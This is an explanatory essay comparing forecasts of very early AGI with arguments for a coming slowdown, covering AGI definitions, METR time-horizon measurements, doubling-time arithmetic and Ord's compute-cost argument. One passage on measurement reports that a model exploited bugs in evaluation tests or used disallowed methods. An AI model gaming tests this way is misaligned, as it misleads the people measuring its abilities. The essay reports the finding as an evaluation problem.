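# Weighing slowdown arguments against forecasts of very early AGI

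## What the two kinds of forecast say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Companies, governments and researchers plan around guesses about when it will arrive, and in late 2026 those guesses differ by decades. Some forecasters expect AI to outperform human experts within a year or two. Others expect the fast progress of recent years to slow from about 2027, as the methods behind it grow more expensive.

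Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, said in February 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Nine months later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

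Ord predicted that the rate of progress would fall, while the AI Futures Project predicted that AI would reach a particular capability in a particular year. Ord did not give a probability or say how large the fall would be, and he did not name any capability that AI would therefore fail to reach by some year. Both forecasts could turn out right, for instance if progress slows late in 2027, after AI has reached the capability, or if it slows only a little.

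"Slowdown" can also mean two different things. Ord had in mind a slowdown caused by technical and economic limits. Companies or governments could also choose to slow down, but the AI Futures Project assumed they would not. Such a deliberate slowdown is possible. In 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. To forecast what will actually happen, readers have to estimate the probability of a deliberate slowdown themselves and combine it with the AI Futures figure.

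New evidence also separates the two statements. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at the historical pace, in one year, and that most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Ord had expected a bit of slowing in 2026, but the measured pace at this one company went up. This does not refute him, because his prediction was mainly about 2027 and after. Outsiders can check only part of the case for METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

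### Which milestone?

People who forecast "AGI" often mean different things by it. The Indian Express describes it as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which is looser than "nearly all cognitive work" and doesn't specify how skilled the humans are. Forecasting organisations write longer definitions so that someone can later judge whether they have been met.

The strictest definition of AGI in common use comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. The institute asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful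 non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, instead asks about a list of tests. Its question on the "first general AI system" requires one unified system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car and score well on specified exams in academic subjects and programming. A second question, on "weakly general AI", has an easier list with no robotics.

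The AI Futures Project avoids the word AGI in its headline forecasts and uses its own milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made this their main subject in August.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) covers the whole of AI research. Imagine a company that must choose between a staff made up only of AI researchers and a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AI at all. SAR is roughly the point at which it would choose the AIs.
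- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

SAR is therefore not AGI, since an AI could in principle be superb at designing and training other AIs and still be a poor lawyer. The forecasters care about SAR because it could start an "intelligence explosion", in which a company uses its SAR to build better AI, which could then improve AI further. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post about the new forecasts, expects TED-AI to come soon after SAR for this reason. The AI Futures Project allows for a longer gap. Its members call SAR likely in 2027 but give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

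### How people measure the pace

Much of the dispute concerns the computation used to build and run AI models. Training compute is the amount used to build a model. Most of it traditionally went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. Inference compute is the amount a finished model uses each time it runs. A model that "thinks" for longer often answers better, but the user pays for that thinking every time. Ord's case for a slowdown is that further gains from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference all require exponentially growing inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause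 the acceleration at Anthropic.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Any one benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many of them into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR's headline result, which is based on the AECI, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An index of this kind can show a change of pace, but it can't show on its own how many points separate today's models from a top human scientist.

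METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows or estimates how long a skilled human needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter measure. That length is measured in human working time, and the AI may take minutes. Early in May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The best figure a few weeks earlier was about an hour and a half. Small differences in the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double, matter a great deal. Going from a three-hour horizon to a 48-hour one takes four doublings, which is 16 months if each takes four months and 28 months if each takes seven.

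Both sides admit that these instruments have limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that results on tidy benchmark tasks greatly overstate the length of the messy real tasks that AI can finish, and that the gap is widening. His post is the most recent full statement of the slower view.

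### Timelines are distributions

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of some milestone. Forecasters usually quote a single year from it, and what that year means depends on which point in the distribution it marks.

A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread evenly over 2030 to 2060. The mode, the most probable single year, is 2027. The median, the year by which the cumulative probability passes one half, is 2029. The mean is about 2035 because the distant years raise it. The forecaster could truthfully give any of these dates when asked for one, so journalists could write three quite different headlines about the same forecast.

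Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028 while the team was still writing *AI 2027*. They kept the story centred on 2027 because that was still his mode.

Most AI timelines have a long right tail, like the invented one, because the milestone cannot arrive before now but could always arrive later. The AI Futures Project gave another reason in reply to a reader's question. Growth in compute and human research labour slows the further ahead one projects, so the same uncertainty about how much more work is needed covers more calendar years. Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI has the same skew. In one reading from the second half of 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from about 11 months before that date to 26 months after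 it.

### The current forecasts

METR's report led forecasters to revise their timelines. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. The day after the report, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is a big assumption. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a less exact forecast in his November lectures. He expects much faster gains in capability within the next year or two (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some people were overreacting, and he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat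 below even. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

The table lists the forecasts that give a number or something close to a number. It includes a figure from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market whose criteria are copied from the harder Metaculus question.

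| Forecaster and date | Milestone | What counts | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 Nov 2026 | SAR | A company would choose it over the best human researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 Nov 2026 | TED-AI | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Presumably the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
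| Mowshowitz, Nov 2026 | SAR | As above | None stated | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, Apr–May 2026 | AGI | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, at limited cost | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, Apr–May 2026 | AGI | As for the experts | As for the experts | Median 2047 |
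| Metaculus, second half of 2026, exact date uncertain | Weakly general AI | Easier list of tests, no robotics | None | Median 3 Sep 2027 |
| Metaculus, same reading | General AI | Adversarial Turing test, robotics, exams | None | Median 8 Nov 2030 |
| Manifold, Apr 2026 | General AI | Same as Metaculus | None | Expected year 2036 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The two Metaculus medians are from the same time, but they are more than three years apart because one question uses a harder list of tests. Manifold reports an expected value rather than a median. A long right tail makes the expected value later, which could explain part of the gap between Manifold's 2036 and the Metaculus date for the same criteria.

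The age of the forecasts also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey on 11 May, almost six months before METR's report, and crowd forecasts can change a lot in less time than that. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, almost ten months later than the date in the newer forecast. It is uncertain when the newer forecast was recorded, so we can't use it to tell whether the crowd moved in response to METR.

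The expert panel's 2050 date assumes that most panelists will come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts thought 80% likely. After accounting for that condition, the typical expert in spring 2026 gave AGI, as the institute defines it, about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians from separate questions, which is not strictly valid.

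But different definitions don't fully explain the gap between that panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. TED-AI, if anything, requires more skill, since it means beating the top experts rather than the 90th-percentile professional. The institute also has requirements about cost, commercial release and agreement among the panelists. These could plausibly delay a "yes" by some years, but they can hardly explain the difference between a 35–65% chance before 2028 and a 20% chance by 2039. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, even allowing for the news that arrived between their forecasts.

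Forecasters who want their own estimate have to work out what dates the arguments for slowdown and for acceleration imply. They also have to consider how often predicted breakthroughs have arrived on time and how similar trends have ended. And they have to decide whom to trust when people who have studied the subject for years look at much the same evidence and give dates more than twenty years apart.

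## From a slower rate to a later date

To turn a rate of progress into an arrival date, a forecaster also needs to know the distance left to the milestone. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's estimate. Cutting the pace from 16 points a year to 8 would delay AGI by seven or eight months if it required a score ten points above today's, and by nearly four years if it required a score sixty points above.

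So a forecaster can expect both a slowdown and early AGI. In *METR Time Horizons*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong calculated in early 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. The contributor expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, but still gave a median estimate of about three years until AGI.

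A slowdown doesn't undo the progress made in the fast years. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months multiply the horizon by about 116, while two years of doubling every seven months multiply it by about 11. Even if 2024 and 2025 were an aberration, AI ended 2025 with horizons roughly ten times as long as the old trend would have produced. That is a lead of about two years over the old trend, and it remains if the old pace returns.

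The same writer argued that at least one of three claims must be true: the benchmarks could saturate without AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. The last two claims are compatible, so a temporary fast pace would not rule out AGI in the late 2020s.

### METR's time-horizon series

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure that most of these calculations use. They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them against the clock. Then they ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

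probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. The model therefore succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

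In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks, including more long tasks than before. The first five rows below come from that release, which METR published before correcting a statistical mistake in March. The last row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
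| GPT-4 (first version) | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The doubling time depends on the trend line's start date. METR got 196 days (about 6.5 months) for the series since 2019, 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023, and 89 days (about 2.9 months) for models since 2024.

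The doubling time also depends on the tasks. With the old tasks, it was 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Human completion times were measured for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the others.

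Readers of the LessWrong post also pointed out that progress on the 80% measure seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3, with Opus 4.6 on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The 50% and 80% measures used to move together, so some of the recent jump at 50% may be noise.

The newest values are the least certain. Since May 2026, METR has warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it updates its estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail very few.

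Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests, or used methods that the tasks disallowed, more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

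### Turning a doubling time into a date

The conversion takes two steps. First, find how many doublings separate the current horizon from the target:

number of doublings = log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Then multiply by the doubling time.

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the start of January 2027, a figure chosen because METR doesn't trust its tasks beyond that length. Reaching a working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, would then take 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.0.

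| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months throughout | 13.5 months (Feb 2028) | 28 months (Apr 2029) |
| 7 months throughout | 24 months (Dec 2028) | 49 months (Jan 2031) |
| 4 months during 2027, then 7 months | 15 months (Mar 2028) | 40 months (Apr 2030) |

The last row includes a slowdown. During 2027 the horizon doubles three times and reaches 128 hours. It is then only 0.4 of a doubling short of a working month, so the slower pace delays that milestone by about one month. A working year is still four doublings away, so the same slowdown delays it by a full year.

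A slowdown in 2027 could delay the working-month date more, but only if it were severe. A slowdown that began in July 2027 would have to lengthen the doubling time from four months to more than ten to delay that date by a year. A forecast of "appreciable slowing in 2027+" could refer to a slowdown that severe or to a much milder one.

The AI Futures Project has done a similar conversion without time horizons. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their April 2025 scenario and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

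In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo were also forecasting a slowdown of sorts. They expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would push the dates later before accounting for any speed-up from AI doing the research. Their estimate of the pace rose to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

### Which assumption matters most?

The calculation depends on the threshold, the starting point and the doubling time. The next table takes the example above, where the current horizon is 16 hours and the threshold is a working month, and changes one input at a time.

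| Change | If doublings take 4 months | If doublings take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Require a working year | 14 months later | 25 months later |
| Require 80% success | 8–10 months later | 14–18 months later |
| Start from 2 hours | 12 months later | 21 months later |
| Start from 71 hours | 9 months earlier | 15 months earlier |

Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the working-month date by 10 months and the working-year date by 21. The threshold therefore matters most in this example. The rate matters more the further away the target is, because the slower rate adds three months for every remaining doubling. The delay hardly affects anyone's plans if one doubling remains, but it grows to two and a half years if ten remain.

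The threshold is also the hardest number to justify, since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI. METR warns that its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can mostly be scored automatically. The human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of an experienced employee. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make real fixes to METR's own code. That ratio may well not hold for long projects, but if it did, a contractor's working month would be only about one to four days' work for a maintainer.

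People can agree about the pace of benchmark progress and disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for multi-decade timelines. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Erdil doubts that high scores mean AGI is close, so a forecast that scores will keep rising quickly wouldn't settle their disagreement.

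The starting point is uncertain even for models that already exist. The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours, almost four doublings short of a working month, to more than 270 hours, which is longer than a working month. Taken literally, the highest estimate would mean that the milestone was reached in June 2026.

Data from real work suggest a much lower starting point. According to OpenAI's figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting a curve through those two points puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, which is why the table includes that value. Success varies widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for running and serving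 models.

Someone who takes the starting point from real work should take the rate of progress from there too. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. They now succeed more often than that on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at that low success rate has more than doubled since March. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so better AI may not account for all of the increase.

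Analysts disagree about whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Naam compares OpenAI's data at 80% success with extrapolations of METR's chart and finds much slower growth between June and October. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are a half or a third of those on METR's tasks, and reports no rapid growth in the gap. It also estimates that horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are around 20 times longer than METR's. A constant gap of a factor of two or three changes only a forecast's starting point, by one or two doublings. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, the doubling time is wrong too, and the error grows with every doubling.

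### A model of a compute slowdown

The example assumed that the doubling time would lengthen from four months to seven. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to derive the change from spending on compute, using a five-step model.

1. A model's time horizon *Y* depends on its "effective" training compute, *A* × *C*. *C* is the number of computing operations used in training, and *A* measures how good the algorithms are. Twice as good an algorithm is worth as much as twice the compute.
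2. Researchers improve *A* by running experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*. The model takes the rate of improvement to be proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.
3. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent rates this takes a matter of months.
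4. Growth in the horizon therefore equals ε × (growth of *C* + λ/β × growth of *E*). The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.
5. If companies keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total. The formula then becomes: growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute.

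Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values the horizon grows almost as fast as compute, which matches what they saw in OpenAI's data.

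Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. Within each family, the models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. After accounting for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the remaining variation in horizons, or 95% when they adjusted for inefficient training. The line flattened a little among the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

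The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast assumes that growth after 2030 stays at the 2029–2030 rate and that chips keep getting cheaper at the historical pace.

The delays grow with the difficulty of the milestone. A one-week horizon at 50% success arrives about two years later than on the old trend. A one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years late at 80%. The example showed the same effect, where the slowdown delayed the working-month milestone by one month and the working-year milestone by twelve. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so it has more doublings left when the slow period starts.

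Some of the assumptions, if wrong, would make the estimated delays too short. If the flattening among the larger models is real, each further doubling needs more compute than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues modeled this case, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

Other assumptions would make the delays too long. The model takes its constant growth rate from 2019–2025, but METR's newer estimates show time horizons growing faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that companies achieved this faster growth without increasing their compute costs any faster than before, which suggests that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. The model also starts from 2025, and any doublings that AI companies complete before spending slows won't have to happen at the slower pace.

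The biggest assumption is in the second step, which treats compute as the only limit on research into algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research keep improving AI without much more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tried adding researchers to the equation. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. (The example's change from four months to seven is a 43% cut, so it roughly matches halved compute growth in this version.) But in that calculation, OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If AI systems count as researchers and their number or skill grows much faster than that, horizon growth can speed up under the same equation even as compute growth slows.

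The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over the research in this way. Its forecasters could accept OpenAI's spending projections and every step of the algebra except the second, and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues project count against that forecast only to the extent that research is limited by compute rather than by the supply of good researchers. They built a website where readers can enter a different spending path.

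### Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

None of this includes the possibility that companies or governments choose to slow down. Lifland and colleagues set that possibility aside when they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. To turn a forecast of this kind into an unconditional one, a reader needs two more numbers:

P(arrival by a date) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival by then, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival by then, given a slowdown)

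Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a substantial deliberate slowdown that comes early enough to matter, and a 5% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 if that slowdown happens. The reader's unconditional probability of TED-AI before 2028 then ranges from 26% (0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 5%) to 47% (0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 5%).

The median of a mixture of two distributions isn't generally the average of their medians. Suppose that without a slowdown, a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028, and that with a slowdown, those chances are 5% and 15%. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the formula gives 36.5% by the end of 2027 and 53.5% by the end of 2028. This moves the median from the end of 2027 to late 2028.

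The reader also needs to know the exact condition. In August, Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts conditional on going as fast as technically feasible. In November, they assumed only that there would be no "substantial" deliberate slowdown. A company that held a model back for two months of safety work would violate the August condition but perhaps not the November one.

The condition "if nobody slows down" has a subtler problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people who ask conditional questions usually want to know about cause and effect, which an ordinary conditional forecast may not show. This matters here because fast progress could alarm people into slowing down.

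Imagine that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast case, SAR arrives in 2027 unless someone intervenes, and in the slow case it doesn't arrive that year. Governments and companies intervene in half of the fast cases and a tenth of the slow ones, and intervention always prevents SAR in 2027. The overall chance of intervention is 30%, and the chance of SAR in 2027 is 25%.

A forecaster asked how likely fast progress would be if nobody intervened could correctly answer 50%, even if progress is fast in only 36% of the cases in which nobody does intervene. The correct calculation multiplies the 36% by 0.7, which gives 25%. Using the 50% instead gives 35%, which is too high. The phrase "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" could describe either the 50% or the 36%. If the AI Futures Project meant its figures in the causal sense, like the 50%, then readers who think that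 alarming progress makes a slowdown more likely should treat the 26–47% range as somewhat too high.

### False disagreements

Some apparent disputes about timelines disappear once both forecasts refer to the same milestone and the same point in the distribution. In the winter of 2025–26, for example, several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, reported that *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his prediction.

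Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but by less than a reader of those articles would think. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, their modal year for AGI was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, about two and a half years later if "2028" means the middle of that year. Comparing the old mode with the new median makes the shift look like three and a half years.

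AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes a further mix-up. The group's website displayed a date that its new model calculated from Lifland's middle estimate for every input. Reporters took this date for Kokotajlo's view and compared it with the year he had considered most likely. Lifland's own median for AGI was about January 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's. The displayed date was also a different kind of statistic from a most likely year, and a date calculated from middle estimates can differ a good deal from the median of the model's full range of results.

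Definitions cause similar trouble. In April 2025 Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. If one article quoted the first date as "when Lifland expects superhuman AI" and another quoted the second, they would seem to contradict each other. The gap can be much larger when different organisations write the definitions. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked 421 people about machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which seems to include physical work. Half of them expected this by 2030. An AI that could run a research laboratory but not repair a roof would meet the definition of SAR but not the survey's.

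Mowshowitz lists other things people call timelines, such as the time until AI has a given effect on the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone who expects SAR in 2027 and a transformed economy in 2035 may agree with an economist who predicts "AGI" in 2035 but uses the term to mean a transformed economy.

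## Reasons to expect slower progress

Once two forecasts refer to the same milestone, they disagree mostly about pace. People who expect slower progress make four main arguments: extra training compute improves models less than it used to, longer thinking costs too much, benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, and shortages or deliberate choices will slow developers down. These arguments concern different years and different parts of the process, so some could be right even if others are wrong.

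### The price of more reinforcement learning

Ord set out his argument about training in October 2025. It has four premises:

1. Larger pre-training runs no longer bring the gains they once did.
2. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger increase in compute than inference does to produce the same gain.
3. Developers could afford to scale up reinforcement learning only because they started with very little of it, and that advantage is running out.
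4. No other method will turn training compute into capability at the old rate.

If all four are true, bigger training runs will contribute less to AI progress than they have so far.

The evidence about pre-training came largely from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ord contrasted the excitement over GPT-4 with the quiet launch of GPT-4.5. OpenAI said the new model wasn't a frontier model and soon announced plans to retire it. Ord admitted that such a change is difficult to measure and that not everyone agrees it happened.

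Ord's figures for reinforcement learning come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The charts plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for inference, respectively. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but he could tell that both axes were logarithmic and that each covered roughly a hundredfold increase.

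Over that range, extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are roughly straight, so:

gain in score = slope × log₁₀(growth in compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points for inference and about 16.5 for reinforcement learning, which Ord rounds to half the inference gain. With that rounding, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain, so matching a 10x rise in inference compute takes a 100x rise in training compute, and matching a 100x rise takes 10,000x.

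OpenAI's chart for its next reasoning model, o3, has a similar slope: a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also compared finished models and found that o1 had to write about three times as much to match o3, which had received ten times as much reinforcement learning. The same threefold difference separates o3 from GPT-5, but this supports his rule only if GPT-5 received another tenfold increase, which he assumed.

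Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates, including one by Epoch AI, suggest that a gain of that size would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, so Ord concluded that one more GPT-sized step would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

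Developers still gained a lot from reinforcement learning (RL) because it was at first a tiny share of training costs. The table shows how the total cost changes when spending on RL grows tenfold at each step and spending on pre-training stays the same.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
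| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that by October 2025 companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat that increase for so little added cost. According to a chart xAI presented in July 2025, its Grok 4 model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase from there would require a million data centres the size of xAI's, which had 200,000 chips, and that training the model would use five years of the world's electricity production.

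Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts much of his framing but calls the data on reinforcement learning thin, since he was reading slopes off a few points on unlabelled axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still cheap.

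The millionfold estimate is very sensitive to this slope. If the slope doubled, matching that of inference, a GPT-sized step would instead take a 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. That would still multiply the cost of training by about 500 for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Epoch AI's objection makes Ord's number unreliable, but reinforcement learning would remain an expensive way to get a gain that large.

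#### What happened in 2026

Early evidence supported Ord. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Companies did scale it up substantially, but he saw no very large jumps, and GPT-5 reached only about three and a half hours. METR's central estimate passed eight hours six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

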